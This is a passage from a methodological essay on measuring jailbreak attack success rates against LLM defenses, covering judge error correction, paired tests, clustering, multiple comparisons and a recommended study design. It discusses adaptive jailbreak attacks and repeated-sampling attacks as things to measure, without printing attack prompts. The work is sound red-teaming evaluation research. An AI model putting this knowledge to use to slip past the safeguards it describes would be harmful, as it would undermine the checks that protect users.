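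Measured fall in ASR = (TPR − FPR) × true fall

Suppose a defense lowers the true success rate from 80% to 10%. With the error rates from model B, the measured ASR would fall from 78% to 36%. The 70-point drop would appear to be 42 points, and the relative reduction would appear to be 54% instead of 88%.

### Correcting the rate

When the two error rates are known, solving the formula for a gives the true rate:

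a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A, this is (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%, and for model B it is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), also 50%. This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it only works if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that TPR is greater than FPR.

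The hypothetical filter from the start had an ASR of 12% with one attempt per request. If the judge had a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 2%, the true rate would be (12 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 17%. The judge's misses would outnumber its false positives, so the filter would look safer than it was.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two errors cancel when

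a = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

This threshold is 75% with the judge's error rates on model B and 40% with those on model A. A strong defense should bring the true success rate well below both, so its measured ASR will usually be too high. In the same test, the measured ASR without the defense may be too low.

Testers have to estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of responses that people have labeled. Any error in these estimates, or in the ASR, grows when they divide by TPR − FPR. With a difference of 60 points, a one-point error in the ASR changes the corrected rate by 1.7 points. With a difference of only 10 points, it changes the corrected rate by 10. (The next section explains how to include this uncertainty in the final interval.)

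Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can be measured once and used to correct every model's ASR if the errors depend only on whether a response is truly a success, and not on which model wrote it. Otherwise, the correction can make a comparison worse. Applying model A's error rates to model B's ASR of 60% would give a "corrected" rate of 73%, widening the false gap between the two equally safe models from 14 points to 23.

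In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a general knowledge test. For one subject, applying the judge's error rates from one model to the other gave a confident estimate that the truly better model was worse. On the biology questions, the true positive rate of the judge, Mistral Large, exceeded its false positive rate by about 9 points for Gemma's answers and 38 for Qwen's. The test measured correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the arithmetic is the same. A comparison of defenses therefore needs human labels for each defense, and preferably for each attack too.

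### False positives near zero

Suppose the true attack success rate is 1% against one defense and 0.1% against another. If the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the expected ASRs are 5.9% and 5.1%. Most of the successes the judge reports are false positives, and they reduce a tenfold difference to a gap of less than one percentage point. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 12,400 requests per defense, compared with about 1,050 with a perfect judge.

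Correcting the rates would solve this problem only if testers knew the FPR very precisely. If they measured it on 100 harmless responses and found five false positives, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 2.2% to 11.2%. At the lower limit, an ASR of 5.9% would correspond to a true rate of 4.0%. At the upper limit, the formula would give a negative number, so the data would be consistent with any true rate from zero to 4.0%.

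A judge that misses most harm makes attacks look less successful than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a measured rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate unless people independently label some responses. The measured rate can't be corrected for missed harm if the judge flags nothing. If a judge caught only 6% of harmful responses, a test with no successes in 100 requests would be consistent with a true success rate of about 60%.

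Repeated attempts make false positives worse. Under the rule that one success is enough, a request counts as broken if the judge makes a single false alarm in any of its attempts. With an FPR of 1% per response and 100 independent attempts,

Chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore have an ASR of 63%. Some Best-of-N tests allow up to 10,000 attempts per request, and an FPR of 0.01% would have the same effect there. The calculation assumes the judge's errors are independent. A judge that always makes the same mistake on similar responses would produce a lower ASR, but never one below the rate for a single attempt.

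Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three procedures. With 100, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the prompted model. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. From an informal reading, one author estimated the real figure at about 42%. Repeating the requests did uncover real failures, but more than half of the keyword rule's successes were probably false.

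### Human labels on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues in March 2026, reported a much larger check against human labels. They used 100 HarmBench requests to test five kinds of attack, including plain requests with repeated sampling, on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Human raters scored 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

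The judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Changing the score at which a response counts as harmful would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

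Combining the judges did not solve the problem either. A majority vote removes errors only if the judges make different ones, and on several requests they agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, probably because they share weaknesses.

These results do not show how accurate the judges are over all responses. Labeling every response would have been too expensive, so Schwinn and colleagues first ran a version of StrongREJECT trained for judging and sent the raters only the responses it flagged. This left out the obvious refusals, which most judges get right, and meant that every harmless response in the sample was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The sample therefore tests the other judges on unusually difficult cases.

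Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are obvious refusals and 1,000 are flagged. A judge that is right on 99% of the refusals and 57% of the flagged responses would be right on about 95% overall. That overall accuracy doesn't make the reported ASR reliable, because the ASR depends on the flagged responses, and the judge is wrong on 43% of those.

The paper also contains inconsistent figures. The abstract gives 6,642 labels and the list of contributions 6,442. The total is probably 6,642, because the team made 2,370 labels and obtained 4,272 through a labeling company. The paper swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless responses, giving 78% for the 1,437 harmful ones and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones. The counts seem to be right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. It gives the judges' average accuracy over all the requests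 as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

If the counts are right, only about 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. The raters used a broad definition of harm that included partial compliance and instructions that would fail in practice, so a stricter definition cannot explain the low figure. The 22% applies only to this collection of responses and may not reflect StrongREJECT's usual performance.

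### A classifier on its own validation set

The HarmBench classifier did much better in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026), which tested it on 596 responses from the classifier's own validation set. It agreed with the majority vote of three human raters on 90% of them. The paper also tested three small prompted models, whose recall was only 65%, 17% and 6%.

The two results for the classifier are compatible. Gao's sample contains ordinary refusals and clearly harmful answers, the kind the classifier's developers had in mind, while Schwinn and colleagues' sample contains only responses that another judge had flagged. A judge's accuracy is measured on one collection of responses, and a new attack or defense may produce a very different one.

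Gao's precision and recall figures imply that about 270 of the 596 responses (45%) were harmful. The other rates follow from that:

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Measured ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 84% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 81% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 89% | 3% | 3% |

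A paper could thus report an ASR of 53% or 3% for the same responses, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instructions for the prompted models, so better wording might have raised their recall. All three were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their results show the risk of relying on unchecked judges but don't establish how well prompted models can judge.

Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. Gao recommends that papers also report the ASR multiplied by the judge's precision, and Schwinn and colleagues use the same correction. It removes false positives but leaves out the harm that the judge missed, because

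ASR × precision = TPR × a

For the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful responses, the corrected rate is 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it is only 8%, because that judge found only about one in six harmful responses, despite its 94% precision. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall. Dividing by recall (TPR) as well would give the true rate, but this requires human labels for some of the responses that the judge did not flag. Schwinn and colleagues had no such labels, so they could correct only for false positives.

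Precision also changes with the true success rate, even if the judge stays the same. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 84% when 45% of the responses were harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 11% for a defense that leaves a true rate of 2%. The measured ASR would be about 18%, and multiplying it by the validation set's 84% precision would give 15%, more than seven times the true rate.

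Multiplying by precision can also overcorrect when a test allows many attempts. An attack succeeds on a request if at least one of the flagged responses is harmful. With ten flagged responses, a precision of 22% and independent errors, the chance of that is 92%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore suggest collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### Stable rankings

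Judges that disagree about success rates may still agree about which models are more vulnerable. If a judge has the same true-positive and false-positive rates on every model, and the true-positive rate is higher, the attack success rate it measures rises with the actual rate, so it ranks the models correctly even if every percentage is wrong.

The best evidence that different judges rank models in roughly the same order comes from *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* by Helm, Liu and Yang (May 2026). They sent 493 attack prompts to 79 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They judged the responses once with a list of 30 refusal phrases and once by prompting GPT-4o-mini. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of attack success rates was 0.87. This measure compares the models' ranks instead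 of their rates, so it is 1 if both judges put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

A correlation of 0.87 is high and would be very unlikely if either judge labeled responses at random. The simple keyword rule may be good enough for sorting a large group of models into more and less vulnerable ones.

But the two judges gave very different rates in the same data, even though the ranking was stable. The average ASR was 51.3% under the keyword rule and 22.6% under GPT-4o-mini. The judges differed by an average of 28.8 points per model, almost exactly the gap between the averages, so the keyword rule gave the higher rate for practically every model. If a company required an ASR below 30%, many of these models would pass or fail depending on the judge. We can't tell from the correlation which judge is more accurate, and both could be wrong in the same way.

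The correlation also doesn't show that the judges agree on close comparisons. With 79 models, it corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 12 places between a model's two ranks. If the rates roughly follow a normal distribution, the judges would disagree on the order of about one in six pairs of models, mostly pairs that are close in the ranking. The correlation is high mainly because the models differ so much in vulnerability, whereas two versions of a defense on the same model usually differ far less.

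Helm and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which model's defense to reuse on a new model. The better way reduced the ASR by 4.1 points more than the other according to the keyword rule, but by only 0.9 points more according to GPT-4o-mini. Although the order stayed the same, the small advantage shrank by more than three quarters.

The correlation also applies only to models. Attacks and defenses can change the style of responses much more than switching models does, and judges often react to style. The translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested fell from first place to last even though the order of the three models, averaged over all the attacks, stayed the same.

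## A test design that makes defense claims comparable

The published rates for the hypothetical filter and warning text from the first example, 12% and 18%, are still not comparable. Suppose a company that runs three language models wants to install one of these defenses and persuades both teams to join a single study.

### The claim and the estimand

The study tests the claim that an attacker who has tuned an attack against the installed defense and gets ten attempts per request will succeed on fewer harmful requests with the filter than with the warning text. The company wants a separate answer for each model because it could install different defenses on them. For each model, the study estimates the ASR with the warning text minus the ASR with the filter, under the one-success rule and a written definition of a harmful response.

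The teams also have to say which requests the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on this for NIST, the US standards agency. According to *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary, the guidance separates accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The interval for the broader population has to be wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test questions but not in the broader population. Attackers won't limit themselves to the company's test requests, so the company needs the wider interval.

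Before anyone runs the test, the teams write down the main comparison, the analysis and the rules for leaving out failed runs.

### Models, requests and attack effort

The panel is the company's three models, A, B and C. A research group without its own deployment should choose a panel before seeing any results.

The study needs 250 harmful requests, 50 for tuning the attacks and 200 for the final test. All versions of the same request should go into the same set. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, initially split mathematics questions within each difficulty level, and most of the original questions in one set also appeared in the other as an easier or harder version. This hardly changed Qiu's main results, but an attack tuned on a request has an advantage if that request reappears in the final test with new wording.

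Each team's defense gets its own adaptive attack, and so does the undefended model. All the attacks use the same attacker model, the same 50 tuning requests and the same maximum number of target calls.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good attacks, since one defense may take longer to break. The teams should publish the success rate on the tuning requests throughout the search. If it was still rising for the filter when the budget ran out but had leveled off for the warning text, an attacker with more time would probably beat the filter more often than its final ASR indicates.

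### Running the test

The teams test each model with no defense, with the filter, and with the warning text, using the same 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests each time. They alternate between the three conditions over the same days so that a change to a hosted model affects all three.

They also run the undefended model twice, to see how much the results change without any defense. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) unintentionally shows why this matters. It reports August 2026 tests of six defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. One defense, a perplexity filter, flagged no prompts in 3,000 records. Yet Phi-4's ASR was 24% without the filter and 11% with it, while Gemma 4's rose from 0% to 5%. Since the filter blocked nothing, it cannot have caused either change, and new random responses or some difference in the setup probably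 did. With 100 prompts per condition, the 13-point fall would still have passed an ordinary significance test (p ≈ 0.02) and looked like an effect of the filter.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs, unless the system will be used at that temperature. A lower temperature changes the model's behavior, and it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot average out. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples.

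Some runs will fail for technical reasons. Pratap and colleagues lost 43 of 600 conversations with one defense and calculated its ASR from the rest. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule for their test of a defense that checks each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. They report technical failures as a separate rate and remove any result with a technical failure rate above 5% from the main table.

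Finally, human raters check the judge in every condition, because each defense changes the kind of response being judged. With an ASR of 20%, only 40 of the 200 requests have a flagged response, so raters can read every flagged response. They also read the responses to a random 100 of the 160 unflagged requests. If they find harm in two of the 100, the true share among unflagged requests is probably between 0.6% and 7.0%, so the judge may have missed between 0.4 and 5.6 percentage points of ASR. The final interval has to include this uncertainty, and the bootstrap described below can add it.

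### A paired comparison on 200 requests

On model A, the filter lowers the ASR from 30% to 20%. The totals alone don't show what happened to each request:

| | Succeeds with filter | Fails with filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without filter | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails without filter | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The filter blocked 30 successes, and ten requests that the model had refused became successes. A paired comparison looks at the change on each request, which is +1, 0 or −1. If b requests change in the filter's favor and c change against it, the standard error of the difference is

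√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 30, c = 10 and n = 200, the standard error is 3.1 points. The ASR fell by 10 points, with a 95% interval of 10 ± 1.96 × 3.1, or about 4 to 16 points.

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only the 40 requests that changed. If the filter had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the chance that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, which is about 0.002.

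An unpaired test treats the two conditions as if they had used different requests. Its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200)

or 4.3 points, which gives an interval of about 2 to 18 points and a p-value of about 0.02. The fall is the same 10 points, but the unpaired test has to allow for the possibility that one condition happened to get easier requests. Here that is impossible, because both got the same ones.

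Pairing reduces variance more when the same requests tend to succeed in both conditions. If success with the filter were unrelated to success without it, about 12 requests would succeed in both conditions. In fact 30 did, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Pairing therefore cuts the variance roughly in half, so an unpaired study would need about 390 requests per condition for the same precision. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

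Some of the 40 changes may come from random variation in the model's responses rather than from the filter. This doesn't bias the test, since random changes should be equally common in both directions, but it widens the interval. Averaging several complete runs per request would narrow it.

Pratap and colleagues used unpaired tests even for defenses that faced the same single-turn prompts as the undefended model. They report that SmoothLLM lowered the ASR on Granite 4.1 from 56% to 49%, with p ≈ 0.32. The published totals are consistent with a paired p-value of 0.016, if the defense blocked seven successes and created none, or about 0.25, if it blocked 17 and created ten.

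McNemar's test also shows how little we can learn about a defense from a model that already refuses almost everything. If adding the defense changes five outcomes, all in the same direction, p = 0.06, and if it changes six, p = 0.03. So if attacks succeed on only five of 200 requests without a defense, even a defense that blocks all five couldn't produce a significant result.

### When the same request appears many times

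Many studies run several attacks with several seeds. With 200 requests, three attacks and five seeds, each condition has 3,000 outcomes, 15 per request. A request that is easy for one attack is often easy for the others, so the 3,000 outcomes are not independent.

The design effect, a measure from survey research, shows how much this matters. If each request has m outcomes and the correlation between two outcomes on the same request is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

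1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 15 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 5.2, so the 3,000 outcomes provide about as much information as 580 independent ones. An analysis that ignores the grouping gives an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

Clustered standard errors correct this by adding up the deviations within each request before squaring them. Let dᵢⱼ be difference j on request i, d̄ the average difference and N the total number of differences. Then

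SE = √( Σᵢ [ Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ − d̄) ]² ) / N

If every request has the same number of outcomes, you can get practically the same answer more easily by averaging the 15 differences on each request and treating the 200 averages as the data.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three ability tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test, 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in ten languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

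The bootstrap can also produce this interval. The computer draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn request keeps all its outcomes, from every attack, seed, model and condition. The computer then recalculates the difference between the defenses, and repeats this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Resampling the 3,000 outcomes one by one would separate outcomes that belong to the same request and make the interval too narrow again.

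The bootstrap is most useful for results whose confidence intervals have no simple formula, such as a relative reduction. It can also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In each round, the computer redraws the human-labeled responses, recalculates the error rates and uses them to correct the ASRs before taking the difference. If the raters found no judge errors in a sample, the bootstrap would show no uncertainty about that error rate, so the teams should use a Wilson interval for it.

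Bowyer and colleagues criticize using Miller's approach on small tests. In their simulations of grouped questions, clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should when there were 100 questions or fewer. They prefer Bayesian models, which can represent the groups directly. I think this matters little for model A, where the study has 200 separate requests and rates of 20% to 30%. It matters much more for a model with an ASR of 2%, or for a test whose requests come from a handful of templates.

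Qiu's results from November 2026 show how bad the second problem can be. The standard deviation of a small model's score on 100 mathematics questions was 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, a 95% interval from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. In a test of programming tasks from two software projects, an interval from resampling whole projects contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project it never did, because there was nothing to resample.

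Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and widens the interval to account for it. This worked well for scores based on single attempts. But with ten templates, the widened interval for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts contained the true value only 76% of the time. Jailbreak tests that use the one-success rule measure the same kind of quantity, so they could have the same problem if their harmful requests are built from a few templates.

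### Many comparisons

The company's study compares two defenses with no defense and with each other on each of three models, for a total of nine comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

Holm's method keeps this chance at 5% or less. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. The first comparison that misses its threshold and all later ones count as not significant. The company can make the correction less strict by naming its main comparisons in advance. If these are the three between the filter and the warning text, the smallest of their p-values has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the other six results are only descriptive.

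*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* compared seven models in pairs and found 14 of the 21 differences significant, without correcting for multiple comparisons. If we apply Holm's method to p-values recalculated from the published rates, nine remain significant, six of them between Mistral-7B and the other models. The study also used unpaired tests even though the models shared the same prompts, and paired tests might well have kept some of the other five significant. It describes itself as exploratory, which is a fair reason not to correct, but then the 14 differences are only suggestions for further testing.

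Li and colleagues have one of the best analysis plans in recent work. They specify exact McNemar tests on identical cases, Holm's correction, and resampling of whole tasks when several attacks share a task. They also decline to average attack success rates across their eight benchmarks, because each defines success differently. But they did not carry out most of the plan. Their main tables contain only the measured rates, and they say they do not claim statistical significance for them.

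In the published counts, an adaptive attack on a Qwen-3.8-27B agent succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without the defense and in none with it. All 21 changes went in the same direction, which gives a p-value of about one in a million. However, all 30 cases came from those where the attacker's goal required something the user had not authorized, which is what the defense checks for. About 40% of the cases in the full benchmark are not of this kind, and we can't infer from this result how well the defense works on them.

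### Claiming that two defenses are equivalent

If the difference between the filter and the warning text is not significant, that doesn't show that they work equally well, because differences between defenses are rarely significant in a small study.

To claim equivalence, the teams have to decide in advance on a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter to the company. With a margin of 5 points, they can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

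Suppose 16 of 200 requests succeed only with the warning text and 14 only with the filter. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 90% interval of −3.5 to 5.5, so the teams could claim neither a difference nor equivalence. With the same percentages on 400 requests, the interval would be −2.2 to 4.2, and they could claim equivalence. If the defenses were equally good and 15% of outcomes differed between them, the teams would need about 510 requests for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

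The margin has to suit the rates being compared. Five points may be reasonable when both defenses leave an ASR of about 30%, but with the same margin, a defense that leaves 5% would count as equivalent to one that leaves 1%.

### Whether 200 requests are enough

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that 200 requests are enough to compare attacks. In its test, the 95% interval for an attack's score was 6.21 points wide on average. The paper says the gaps between attacks usually exceed 10 points, and that a comparison would detect a gap that large more than 90% of the time.

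The claim holds for their score. An interval of that width corresponds to a standard error of 1.6 points, which gives about a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two such scores. But their score gives partial credit, unlike a yes-or-no ASR. Each request has a checklist averaging about four items, such as a necessary tool or step, and a response earns the share of items it contains. A yes-or-no ASR on 200 requests would have an interval that narrow only if the ASR were near 5% or 95%. At 30%, the interval would be about 13 points wide.

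The table shows the approximate chance of finding a significant difference with 200 requests. For the yes-or-no ASR, I assume that the lower rate is 20% and that one request in five has a different outcome in the two conditions.

| True difference | GuidedBench score | Yes-or-no ASR, unpaired | Yes-or-no ASR, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 points | 61% | 22% | 36% |
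| 3 points | 27% | 11% | 16% |

So 200 requests are enough for a 10-point difference if the analysis is paired, but far too few for a 3-point one. The number of requests needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and s is the share of requests whose outcome changes. With s = 20%, this gives about 150 requests for 10 points, 620 for 5 points and 1,730 for 3 points.

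Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. Under the example's assumptions, pairing cuts the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, but the calculation uses 1/9, so the answer should be about 730. The example also assumes that scores can take any value between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes like those above, even 1,000 requests would be too few.

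### One model for all the results

The analysis so far treats each of the company's models separately. A hierarchical logistic model combines all the results in one equation. Let p be the probability that attack a succeeds on request r when the target model is m and the defense is d. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + M[m] + R[r] + A[a] + D[d] + I[d, m]

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right side,

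- μ is the overall level;
- M[m] is how vulnerable the target model is;
- R[r] is how easily the request succeeds;
- A[a] is how strong the attack is;
- D[d] is the average effect of the defense, which is zero when there is no defense;
- I[d, m] is how much the effect on this target model differs from the average effect, and is also zero without a defense.

The odds ratio for defense d on target model m is exp(D[d] + I[d, m]). The analysis treats the values of M, R, A and I as draws from separate normal distributions around zero, and estimates the spread of each distribution from the data. This is a generalized linear mixed model. NIST tried this type of model on 22 leading AI models and three ability tests, where it often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but relied on more assumptions.

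The last term, I, allows partial pooling, a compromise between one average for all models and a separate estimate for each. Suppose s is the standard error of the effect measured on one model, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across models. The combined estimate is then approximately

w × (effect measured on this model) + (1 − w) × (average effect), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The less precise the model's own result, the more the estimate moves toward the average. Suppose a defense has an average effect of −1.2 (an odds ratio of 0.30) but a measured effect of zero on model C. With s = 0.3 and τ = 0.4, w is 0.64 and the combined estimate for model C is −0.43 (an odds ratio of 0.65).

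If the zero was bad luck, 0.65 is closer to the truth. Across many models, partial pooling produces smaller errors on average than separate estimates. It also reduces the winner's curse when a developer picks the model with the best result.

But model C may be a real exception. The analysis would then estimate that the defense cuts the odds of success by a third on a model where it does nothing. Model C's own result is the better starting point for anyone concerned with the worst case. The attack term has a similar limit, because it describes attacks drawn at random from a population, whereas a real attacker will use the strongest one.

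Three models are also too few to estimate τ. Even if we measured the three effects without error, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from about half the calculated value to more than six times it, so the weight w would be little more than a guess. Partial pooling makes more sense for a benchmark with 20 or 30 models, preferably from many developers.

The equation also assumes that each request is equally easy on every model. If that's wrong, the intervals may be too narrow unless the analysis adds a term for each combination of request and model. For the company's study, I would report the separate paired results and use the hierarchical model only as a check.

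### A results table with every model

The company's results fit into one table. The numbers are invented, except for model A's first two rates, which come from the example above. ASRs and refusal rates are in percent, differences are in percentage points, and paired 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, filter | ASR, warning text | Fall with filter | Fall with warning text | Filter's lead over warning text | Harmless refusals (none / filter / warning) |
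|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 10.0 (4.0 to 16.0) | 4.0 (−1.9 to 9.9) | 6.0 (0.9 to 11.1) | 4.0 / 9.2 / 5.2 |
| B | 62.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 27.0 (19.7 to 34.3) | 29.0 (21.6 to 36.4) | −2.0 (−8.2 to 4.2) | 1.2 / 6.4 / 2.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 (−0.4 to 4.4) | 2.5 (−0.1 to 5.1) | −0.5 (−2.2 to 1.2) | 8.0 / 13.2 / 14.4 |

A note under the table should give the exact model versions, the test dates, the source and number of the requests, the ten attempts, the tuning budget, and the judge and its error rates in each condition.

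The filter has the lower average ASR, 19.0% against 20.2%, but the warning text has the lower rate on two of the three models. The study suggests the filter is better on model A but doesn't establish it, because the exact p-value is 0.04, above the 0.017 threshold set by Holm's method. On model B, both defenses work well, but the warning text seems the better choice because it causes fewer refusals of harmless requests. Without a defense, attacks on model C succeeded on only eight requests, too few to say much about either defense.

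A defense can lower the average ASR across models while the ASR on one of them rises, as the August audit shows. Of the defenses that Pratap and colleagues tested, Self-Denoised Smoothing had the lowest average ASR, 10.7% compared with 13.3% without a defense. It halved the ASR on Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%, but on Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%. The other four models had a rate of 0% with and without it. Pratap and colleagues publish the rate for every model, so a developer who uses Phi-4 can see the increase.

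### A minimum version

This design takes more work than a small research group can do for every paper. The company's final test requires up to 24,000 responses to harmful requests, including the second undefended run. Tuning nine attacks, one for each combination of model and condition, would probably take more than that, and human labeling adds several days of work.

Some of the improvements require no new data. A group that has already run two conditions on the same requests can do a paired analysis of the existing responses and report the rate for each model instead of the average.

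For a new defense, I would accept the following as a minimum:

- two target models, at least one of which the attack often beats without a defense;
- no defense, the new defense and the best existing one, all on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests;
- one public adaptive attack, with the same tuning budget and ten attempts per request in every condition;
- a person who reads every flagged response and 50 unflagged ones per condition;
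- a public file with the outcome for each request, model and condition, but without the harmful text.

This takes at most 6,000 responses to harmful requests. With 100 requests, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points if a fifth of the outcomes differ between the two defenses. That is enough to identify a much better defense, but not to rank two similar ones. The group would have to limit its claim to the two models and one attack it tested.

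If the budget is still too large, I would cut the second model before cutting the undefended condition or the human labels. A careful result on one model is useful to people who run that model. Other researchers can also use the public file to add models later and calculate paired intervals for the larger panel, if they use the same requests, attack budget and judge.
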